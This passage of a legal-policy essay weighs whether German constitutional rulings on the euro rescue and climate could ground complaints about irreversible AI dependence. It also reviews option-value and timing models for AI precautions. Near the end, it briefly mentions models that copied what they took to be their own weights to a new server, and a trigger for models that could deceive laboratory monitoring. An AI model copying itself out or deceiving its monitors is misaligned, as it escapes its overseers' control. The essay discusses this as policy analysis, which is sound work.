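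The complainants still lost on the fiscal treaty, which has no exit clause. The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that the parties could always end Germany's membership by agreement, that Germany could withdraw if circumstances changed fundamentally, and that the treaty would lose its basis if Germany left the European Union. In its final ruling on the rescue fund in March 2014, the court did not require an exit clause either, because the fund's rules capped Germany's liability at about €190 billion.

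In the fourth case, the European Central Bank (ECB) had announced a programme for buying government bonds but never used it. More than 11,000 people joined one of the complaints, objecting that the German government had done nothing to stop the programme. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 21 June 2016* (2016) confirmed that German state bodies must counter EU acts that exceed the EU's powers or violate the core of the Basic Law. According to the court's press release, *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016), the government's inaction violated nobody's right to vote as long as the programme stayed within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice.

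| Year | What the complainants attacked | Result | Condition the judges attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Guarantees of €170 billion | Rejected | The government must normally get the budget committee's consent first |
| 2012 | Permanent rescue fund and fiscal treaty | Mostly unsuccessful, after a summary review | Germany must secure declarations on its liability cap and on parliament's access to information |
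| 2014 | The same, in the final ruling | Rejected | Parliament must make sure Germany can always pay on time, so that it keeps its votes in the fund |
| 2016 | Failure to act against the ECB | Rejected | Germany's central bank may take part only if, for example, the volume of purchases is limited from the outset |

The complainants lost all four cases, but each time the judges attached a condition that kept German institutions in control. A complainant in an AI case could realistically hope for a similar result.

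### Whether a majority may decide irreversibly

The idea that a majority should not take decisions its successors cannot reverse dates back to at least the early 1980s. In 1984, when West Germans were fighting over nuclear power and new missiles, Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe edited *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie*, a collection of essays on the limits of majority rule. People who lose a vote have a good reason to accept the result if they can win the next one and change the policy. They lose that reason if the policy's effects are permanent. In a 1981 book, the legal scholar Hasso Hofmann had raised the related problem that later generations will have to guard nuclear waste they never agreed to.

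Turning this into a ban on irreversible decisions would be problematic because refusing to decide can also be irreversible, and a minority could block almost any decision by calling it permanent.

The judges in the euro cases did not adopt such a ban. They wrote, more narrowly, that democracy depends on fundamental *legal* reversibility. A law on nuclear power is reversible in this sense because parliament can repeal it, even though the waste remains. The 2012 wording, "irreversible legal prejudice", is equally narrow, but the 2011 judgment also mentions powers that erode de facto. A complaint about AI would depend on the wider 2011 wording, because parliament could nearly always repeal the statute that introduced the AI system.

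France's Constitutional Council has ruled on a case where the consequences themselves were permanent. French law provides for burying long-lived radioactive waste deep underground at a planned site called Cigéo. Environmental associations objected that later generations could not undo this choice. In *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC du 27 octobre 2023* (2023), the Council held for the first time that when a legislature adopts measures that could cause serious and lasting harm to the environment, it must ensure that present choices do not compromise the ability of future generations to meet their own needs, "preserving their freedom of choice" in this respect.

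The Council then upheld the law, which defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue with the site or to reconsider earlier choices. The site must stay reversible for at least a hundred years, and operators must be able to retrieve stored waste. Work starts with a pilot phase, reviews follow at least every five years, and only a new act of parliament can authorise final closure. The associations thought a hundred years far too short for such waste. The Council found the safeguards sufficient, partly because the law protects health and the environment from the waste and does not leave later generations the whole burden. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, later found that the project itself met the reversibility requirement.

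The Council therefore accepted that France would one day close the site and give up the choice, provided that it proceeded in stages and that a later parliament took the last step. A contribution from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) to a public debate on radioactive waste argues that this may not be enough, because without concrete measures for checking reversibility, parliament may lack the information to judge whether the project complies, and courts may have no objective criteria.

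The decision on radioactive waste does not transfer easily to AI, since it concerns environmental harm and does not bind German judges. Its reasoning still helps a complainant in one respect. The waste already exists, so every option burdens somebody, including leaving it above ground. A state that gives its work to AI does not have that excuse, because it could also keep people who know how to do the work.

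### A tax administration that depends on AI

Because the euro rulings mostly protect parliament's control of the budget, tax collection is a suitable test case. German law has allowed fully automated tax assessments since 2017, unless something in a case gives an official reason to look at it. Suppose that in 2027 parliament passes a statute that lets a private company's AI system assess nearly all taxes, choose whom to audit and predict how much money a change in the law would raise.

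It works well, and the tax offices stop training officials. By 2037 the experienced ones have retired or changed jobs. The system has grown so complicated that only other AI systems can modify it, and nobody can reliably check their work. Then voters elect a majority that has promised a new tax on land. Parliament passes the law, but no official can say whether the system applies it correctly or whether the revenue forecast is honest. If parliament switches the system off, most tax revenue stops.

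How long would it take to go back? Assume, with invented figures, that the offices need 60,000 officials, that training takes three years and that the colleges can admit 6,000 people a year:

- 60,000 ÷ 6,000 = 10 yearly intakes
- the tenth intake starts after 9 years and finishes after 9 + 3 = 12 years

That is three full terms of the Bundestag. If the offices had kept 30,000 officials, five intakes would be enough, the last would finish after seven years, and half the staff would be available from the first day.

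A complainant could draw three arguments from the euro rulings. The most direct is that parliament no longer controls its revenue. Parliament can still pass tax laws, but if it can neither verify that the AI system carries them out nor manage without the system, its control of the budget may have "effectively failed" for an appreciable period.

The complainant can also argue from the lack of inspection. The 2012 ruling holds that parliament must have access to the information it needs to assess the basis and consequences of its budget decisions, and counts the core of this right among the principles that even a constitutional amendment may not remove. In the euro cases, however, the information existed, and the danger was that secrecy rules would keep it from parliament. No ruling requires the state to be able to explain its own software. A judge would have to extend the principle to cover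 information that nobody has, but the extension seems small, since parliament lacks the information it needs in either case.

Third, in the 2014 ruling the Federal Constitutional Court repeated that every official act that decides something must be traceable to the people. Normally an unbroken chain of appointments leads from parliament to the official, who is also bound by statutes and by the government's instructions. Strength in one of these links can make up for weakness in another. An AI system holds no office, so its connection to the people would have to come almost entirely from statutes and instructions, which can't provide it if nobody knows whether the system obeys them. This objection would apply from the first day that nobody could check the system, whatever happened to later parliaments.

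### From a costly choice to a foreclosed one

Cost alone will not persuade the court. It accepted possible losses of €170 billion, so spending a few billion on new tax software would hardly trouble it. In 2012 it said that even a worrying long-term rise in public debt is not a constitutionally relevant impairment of parliament's powers, although debt narrows what parliament can do in practice. The government would compare dependence on AI with dependence on creditors, and the comparison is fairly good as long as parliament can still pay to end the dependence.

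On the most plausible reading of these rulings, a choice is foreclosed when no majority could carry it out within an appreciable period, even with all the money it could raise. The court has never said how long that period is. One full term of the Bundestag would be a defensible minimum, because voters could then elect a majority to change course and see it fail for lack of means before the next election. The twelve years in the example would clearly exceed this. If half the officials were still in place, parliament would still have a choice, because it might keep the most important taxes going and change the rest gradually, though this would be expensive and unpleasant.

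The answer also depends on how good AI becomes, because parliament might be able to replace one AI system with another instead of returning to manual work. If another company's system could take over within weeks, parliament would depend on AI in general but not on this system, and it could introduce its land tax. The choice is foreclosed only if the replacement would also be impossible to check, or if the old system controls the records that any replacement would need.

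The court may be satisfied by an exit that is legally available but very hard to use. It considered Germany free to leave the fiscal treaty partly because Germany could leave the European Union, a far more drastic step than replacing software. A complainant would have to answer that leaving a treaty takes only political will and some time, while even a determined government could not train 60,000 officials quickly.

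A more practical problem is that a complaint against a statute must reach the court within a year of the statute taking effect. In 2014 the judges dismissed part of a complaint about the ECB's payment system partly because it came too late, and a later amendment did not restart the period because it imposed no new burden. Here the deadline would fall in 2028, when the tax offices would still be full of experienced staff and the government could call the danger speculation. By 2037 the danger would be real, but a complaint would be nine years too late.

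A parliamentary group could also sue on the Bundestag's behalf, as the Left party's group did in the euro cases, but its deadline is only six months. The complaint would therefore have to come early and attack what the statute lacks, such as a duty to keep trained staff or a requirement that parliament approve each extension of the system's tasks. The judges attached similar conditions in the euro cases. Later amendments that gave the system new powers could also allow new complaints.

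### Dependence that private firms create

Dependence can also arise without any decision by the state. Suppose banks, hospitals and power companies come to rely on the same few AI systems, and a later parliament wants to ban one of those systems but can't without cutting off people's wages and electricity. Its freedom to decide has shrunk just as much as in the tax case.

The right to vote probably doesn't cover parliament's failure to prevent dependence on AI companies. In 2011 one complainant objected that the German government had failed to act against speculators who were betting on the collapse of euro countries. The judges refused to consider the objection. A complaint that the legislature failed to act needs an express mandate in the Basic Law that essentially determines what parliament must do, and the judges saw no comparable basis for a duty to act against the speculators. The Basic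 Law contains no express mandate to keep the economy independent of AI companies.

The 2016 ruling seems more promising because it obliges German state bodies to act against an outside institution, but that duty follows from parliament's transfer of power. The institution was part of the EU, which has power over Germany only because parliament transferred it. Parliament has transferred no sovereign powers to an AI company, however much influence the company gains from its customers' dependence. The argument would be stronger if a statute required hospitals or banks to use a certified system and only one company could supply it, since parliament would then have created the dependence itself.

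### Successors, delegation and the limits of the euro cases

Every parliament binds its successors to some extent. When Germany closed its last nuclear power stations, it made a return to nuclear power very difficult, because the engineers found other work and the plants are being dismantled. Hardly anybody would say that this violated the right to vote. The tax example also involves lost skills and a law that later members can repeal formally but not in practice, so a complainant has to explain why it violates the right to vote when the nuclear closures did not.

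The best explanation is that parliament can still govern a country without nuclear power. It can subsidise wind farms, import electricity or raise taxes to pay for either. Losing control of the tax system would affect all its other decisions, because they cost money. In its euro rulings, the Constitutional Court gave the budget special protection for a similar reason, calling it the place where parliament weighs the burdens it imposes against the benefits it grants. On this view, the right to vote would protect only the few functions on which most other political choices depend. Tax collection, the drafting of laws and command of the police might qualify for protection, but a municipal parking system would not.

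Binding a parliament can also protect its successors. In its 2011 and 2012 rulings, the court defended the constitutional limit on borrowing because it restricts parliament now to preserve its freedom later, and the climate order cites the 2011 passage. A statute requiring tax offices to keep trained officials would work the same way. But the judges left it primarily to parliament to decide how much present freedom to give up for this purpose. Jahn (2022), in *Internationaler Klimaschutz mithilfe nationaler Verfassungsgerichte*, reports that some scholars accused even the climate ruling of impairing democratic self-determination. They would probably object more strongly if judges told parliament how to staff tax offices.

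The government's strongest objection is that the euro cases were about the transfer of power out of Germany. The 2011 judgment limits complaints under Article 38 to structural changes in the organisation of the state, "such as may occur" when it transfers sovereign powers to the EU. A tax office that buys software transfers no such powers. In 2014 the judges also refused to let voters use Article 38 to challenge how parliament divides work between its full assembly and its committees.

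To answer this objection, the complainant has to rely on the words "such as", which present a transfer to the EU as an example, and on the way the judges treated the guarantees in the euro cases. Those guarantees also transferred no formal powers, but the judges considered them because their effects might be equivalent to a transfer if the Bundestag could no longer decide its budget on its own responsibility. It doesn't help the complainant that parliament never approved a loss of power. Parliament had approved the guarantees, and the judges reviewed them anyway, because parliament may not give away its core powers even if it wants to.

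That reasoning depends on what parliament can still do, not on who has gained the power, so it could cover a machine in a German tax office. But the guarantees implemented international agreements, and none of the four rulings concerns a purely domestic arrangement. A court could reasonably decline to extend the reasoning to domestic cases, especially since voters can normally remove a German government that organises its offices badly. The complainant would reply that new ministers inherit the same system and lack the same officials.

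## Weighing present freedom against future freedom

Even if a complainant shows that a current German AI law will force a later parliament to impose harsh restrictions, the complaint can still fail if the law divides freedom proportionately between now and later. In the climate case, the Federal Constitutional Court compared the burdens on people before and after 2030 without examining the job losses and expense that early action might cause. A court could hardly ignore such effects in an AI case, because the precautions the complainant wants would restrict other people, who also have fundamental rights.

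Those people would also have an easier case. If parliament bans a developer from training a model, the ban is an ordinary interference with the developer's freedom today, and the developer can challenge it without any theory about future freedom.

### The price of precautions today

An AI rule can restrict research, the choice of occupation, and the use of property such as chips and data centres. It can also cut off customers' access to AI models. In June 2026, an American order aimed at foreigners led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone for almost three weeks.

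In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates what customers would lose if a developer had to put safety research first. His model covers the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, which would take 18 months at full speed. The developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a developer that starts a year late can do the same research on stronger models with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

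In the strictest version, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If safety research is more productive than this version assumes, 7.5 months of it at the start can be enough, and the five-year loss falls to 4.1%. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements, and nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

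Giving up 13% of a service to avoid a 75% chance of catastrophe is the kind of easy-looking choice that judges should distrust, for reasons Lindner (2024) explains in *Freiheit in der Klimakrise*. During the pandemic, some German courts weighed life and health against a walk alone at night and upheld the curfew. Almost any restriction survives such a comparison, and Lindner fears that climate protection will always win in the same way. The problem would be worse with AI, since nothing outweighs human survival in the abstract.

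He therefore wants to add two steps to the usual four-step proportionality test. Parliament would have to show that its aim needs pursuing at the time, and judges would have to consider collateral damage, such as the effects of school closures on families. He also wants judges to ask how much the particular measure contributes to its aim when they weigh the loss of freedom.

A purely German ban on very large training runs would probably fail on that last question. Most leading developers work in the United States and China, so the ban would greatly restrict research freedom while barely reducing the worldwide danger. Researchers might also leave, taking knowledge that German inspectors would need. The court did not let Germany excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions. But Lindner argues that a single measure, such as a ban on all private mobility to protect the climate, can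 still be disproportionate if it achieves very little.

A rule is easier to justify if it works regardless of what other countries do. For example, requiring hospitals and tax offices to keep staff and procedures that work without AI would cost money but take away little freedom, and it would give people in Germany some protection even against a dangerous system from abroad.

The freedoms at risk later are mostly the same ones that precautions would restrict now, plus privacy if the police have to search homes for chips. A programmer might face a reporting duty in 2027 or a ban on her work in 2035. By this comparison, a mild precaution such as registering new chips is worth taking early even if the later ban is fairly unlikely. But a complainant who demands a ban now asks the state to impose, with certainty, the kind of loss the argument is supposed to prevent.

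### Deaths while people wait

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day and expects that AI far more capable than people could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the probability x that it kills everyone is low enough:

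- (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%

If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be much lower:

- (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below about 33%

The 97% therefore depends almost entirely on how good one expects the medicine to be.

Another of Bostrom's models lets the risk fall while people wait. It starts at p and falls by a fixed share g each year, with r = −ln(1 − g). The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the AI arrives and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The delay that gives living people the most expected years is:

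- t = ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)] ÷ r

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they do best not to wait at all. The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Even someone who cares only about people alive today should often wait, but only if safety work reduces the risk in the meantime. In the top row the risk hardly falls, so some people die during the wait and the survivors gain almost nothing.

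Bostrom leaves out people who are not yet born. Many ethicists would object, but the omission fits the climate ruling fairly well, since only living people could bring complaints in that case. Adding up years of life fits German law less well. In 2006 the court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, partly because the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save a larger number. No German judge would settle an AI case by counting life-years, though the comparison isn't exact, because Parliament accepts statistical risks to life whenever it regulates traffic.

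The model is more useful for showing who disagrees with whom. Older and sick people have less time to wait, so they should prefer faster development, while healthy young people can wait longer. The climate complainants were mostly young. In an AI case, a 75-year-old with cancer might appear on the other side and argue that she will die if development is delayed by five years.

She would have some support in German law. In a 1999 decision on kidney donation between living people, the court held that a statute can affect the right to life and physical integrity if it keeps a sick person from a treatment that medicine could offer. But her claim would concern a treatment that nobody has developed yet, and a limit on general-purpose models need not stop researchers from using specialised AI to look for it. A year's delay would also cause fewer deaths than the 62 million that Bostrom's daily figure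 implies, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicts that people will quote it as a technically correct case for acceleration. Bostrom, apparently, replies that he does not, all things considered, endorse this way of counting and is examining one part of a more complicated ethical view. The paper recommends moving quickly until very capable AI exists and then being ready to pause before deploying it, since researchers can test a finished system better than an imagined one. That advice is risky if someone can steal or publish the finished system during the pause.

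### What waiting has to teach

Economists have studied a simpler version of this choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should hold back from developing a natural area that it could not later restore. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same idea that year. A society that waits can still develop the land later, but if it builds at once, it can't use anything it later learns about the value of the area it destroyed. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

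Suppose that allowing a new AI system now gains 10 with a probability of 0.9 and loses 50 with a probability of 0.1:

- allow it now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Now suppose parliament can wait for one period. Waiting reduces the gain by 3, but reveals whether the system is dangerous, so parliament allows it only if it is safe:

- wait and learn: 0.9 × 7 = 6.3

Waiting is better here. It stops being better if it costs too much or teaches nothing:

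- wait at a cost of 6 and learn: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6
- wait at a cost of 3 and learn nothing: 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.3

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between waiting with and without learning. Here it is 6.3 − 1.3 = 5, which equals the expected loss that parliament avoids. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has this value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. Even an imperfect test can provide some of this value. If it never raises a false alarm and detects a dangerous system with probability s, waiting is worth 1.3 + 5s, which exceeds 4 when s is more than 54%.

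Some proposed pauses would fail this condition. According to Gan, one option on the AI Futures Project's list is to stop improving the most capable models and use all computing power to serve customers. The developer would then do no safety research and learn little during the pause. Gan also distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of continuing to use the present one. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues.

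Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead. This is often untrue of AI, because people learn a great deal by building and using it. Suppose that, in the example, parliament allows a trial at a tenth of full scale during the waiting period. It recovers a tenth of the 3 that waiting costs, and risks a tenth of the loss:

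- small trial: 0.9 × 7.3 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.07

This is nearly as good as learning without any risk. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, most of the advantage disappears:

- small trial with the full loss: 0.9 × 7.3 − 0.1 × 50 = 1.57

A developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights "as a trial" cannot take them back if the trial fails, the way a tax office can drop new software after trying it in one district.

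Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to expand a technology that nobody can scale back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but cares less about the harm or gains more from success. The regulator caps the firm's speed at the rate she would choose herself, given what she knows. The firm may go slower, and the limit changes as new information arrives. They prove that this adaptive limit gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's within the model. If the technology has a finite number of levels, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will still want to follow later.

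This supports a rule that changes with the evidence rather than a fixed ban. But the model has only one firm and no foreign rival, and it assumes that the regulator can calculate her best path. Parliament would first have to estimate how dangerous AI is, and experts don't agree on that.

### When a precaution becomes permanent

The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be irreversible as well as its benefits, for example when a company has to buy equipment with only one use. Restrictions on AI might themselves become permanent. Bostrom describes how a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban, and how enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that moves society towards totalitarianism. Opponents of strict AI rules could then use the argument from future freedom themselves, saying that parliament is giving the state surveillance powers that later voters will be unable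 to take back.

A parliament could make a ban permanent without any bad intent, by postponing its end at every review for a sensible reason each time. Bostrom similarly describes a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one actor dominated AI or an international body had wide control over the timing. A German statute is therefore unlikely to end AI development for good, but a strictly enforced worldwide treaty might. The euro rulings would also matter for such a treaty, since the court wants later majorities to be able to reconsider Germany's commitments.

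In the numerical example, if a ban becomes permanent with probability k and a permanent ban is worth nothing, then waiting and learning is worth 6.3 × (1 − k). This is better than allowing the system now as long as k is below about 37%. So a moderate chance of permanence makes a precaution less valuable, but it is still worth taking. Parliament can lower k by writing an end date into the law.

A later parliament can repeal a ban, even one that officials and voters have become used to, but no statute can recall published model weights. This difference favours precaution only while elections and courts still work, because a surveillance system strong enough to keep a government in power would be as hard to reverse as publishing the weights.

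### A path instead of a ban

The climate ruling did not require any bans. The Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged in paragraph 248 that the state can neither develop all the necessary alternatives itself nor prescribe them by statute. Parliament had to create conditions and incentives for others to develop them, which is why the judges asked for an early emissions path.

An AI path would have to depend on abilities more than on dates. Parliament can decide how much CO2 Germany may emit in 2035, but it cannot know what AI will be able to do by then. It could publish a list of dangerous abilities and set a consequence for each. For example, if a public laboratory found that a model could spread to outside computers without human help, its developer might be barred from publishing the weights. If the model could also deceive the laboratory's monitoring, the developer might have to stop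 training stronger models until the monitoring improved. These triggers would need careful wording. Models in one experiment have already copied what they took to be their own weights to a new server, so a loosely worded trigger could apply on the day the law took effect.

Bostrom's simulations support this approach. In one of them, a developer starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and tests the system repeatedly as safety work proceeds. Letting the test results decide when to launch works better than choosing a date in advance. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% risk fails each one with a probability of only 20%. If the risk stayed the same, the chance of passing five tests in a row would be:

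- at 10% risk: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%
- at 20% risk: 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%
- at 80% risk: 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

Such tests can identify the worst systems but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A trigger based on them should therefore impose restrictions when a model fails, but a pass should not be taken as proof of safety.

Triggers also give people less notice than dates do. A company would know what will happen once a model reaches a certain ability, but not when the model will reach it. Parliament could partly make up for this by publishing a yearly forecast of how close the best models are to each trigger.

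The table sets out the main parts of such a path and the nearest thing that exists for AI.

| Part of an AI path | Counterpart in the climate ruling | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A published list of abilities that trigger stricter rules | Early notice of future emission limits | A computing-power threshold in the EU's AI Act, and ability thresholds that companies choose for themselves |
| A fixed consequence for each trigger | Enough detail to show which activities must change | A general duty on developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks |
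| Review dates, and restrictions that end unless parliament renews them | Extending the path in stages | Periodic reviews of the AI Act by the European Commission |
| Money for safety research and monitoring equipment | Incentives to develop alternatives | No binding amount in the AI Act |
| Parliament settles the essential points | The same | EU lawmakers set the threshold, and the Commission can change it |

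The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. An EU code of practice from July 2025 comes closer to setting a path. Developers who sign it define levels of risk in advance and explain which they consider acceptable, and they must include loss of control among the risks they cover. But signing is voluntary, and the developers themselves decide where to set the levels and which are acceptable.

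The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also link dangerous abilities to safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite all three companies as evidence that many leading developers want more time to reduce risks. But the companies can rewrite these frameworks whenever they like. In its 2025 version, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the safeguards could weaken just when the danger grows. The climate judges did not let even the government set yearly emission amounts without criteria from parliament, and they would presumably be even less willing to accept a framework that the regulated companies write themselves.

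The German parliament could not enact every part of this path because the EU's AI Act already regulates general-purpose models. Germany would mostly have to press for triggers at EU level, but it could still fund safety research, develop monitoring equipment, and require its own authorities to be able to work without AI. The climate judges thought that binding German targets might influence technology elsewhere, partly because of demand in the German market (paragraph 250). German hospitals and authorities could have a similar, though smaller, influence if they bought only AI systems that they could replace.

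Support for research may be the most valuable part. In Gan's scenario, the final model starts out 57 times as dangerous as his limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. At full effort this takes about 17 months, if the forecasters are right about how productive the research is. The developer has 30 months to do this research and develop the model before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the forecasters think, no rule can meet both the limit and the deadline. With better evidence about its productivity, parliament would know whether a mild rule is enough, and so might spare people a strict one.

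If every AI rule expired automatically, a busy or deadlocked parliament could let protections lapse by accident. It would be safer to let only the harsh measures expire, such as a halt on training, and to keep the duties to report, test and maintain a fallback until parliament repeals them.

### Judges and technology policy

A government defending its AI law would object that elected politicians should decide on technology, because judges cannot run experiments or follow a field that changes every month, and voters cannot remove judges who get it wrong. It could quote the 1978 decision on nuclear power, which the climate ruling relied on. In that decision, the court said that where the facts are uncertain, parliament and the government bear the political responsibility, and courts should not replace the politicians' assessment with their own.

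The Federal Constitutional Court faced a similar objection in 2021, that Article 20a leaves climate targets entirely to parliament. It answered in paragraph 206 that the article exists partly to counterbalance a political process that is organized around short election cycles and gives future generations no voice. The article could not do this if day-to-day politics alone decided what it means.

No similar constitutional article covers AI, and a court that relied on short election cycles alone to justify review could review almost any long-term policy, from schools to railways.

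The argument about election cycles also fits AI less well the sooner the danger arrives. Politicians can ignore a problem that is 30 years away, but if people might lose control of AI within one or two terms of the Bundestag, many of today's members will still be in office and will have to answer for it. Most of the people affected can vote now, although minors cannot. The argument better suits slow changes, such as public offices losing their skills over 20 years.

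The complainant's best reply is to ask the court for a narrow order. In 2021 the court told parliament only to fill a gap in its plan. A similar AI judgment would require parliament to decide which AI abilities trigger which measures and when it will review them, but would leave those choices to parliament. This would involve the judges in technology policy much less than a ruling on how many operations a training run may use.

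Parliament could comply and still disappoint the complainant. If it debated the danger openly, set high triggers, and explained why it accepted the remaining risk, the judges would probably uphold the law, even if many safety researchers thought the triggers were far too high.
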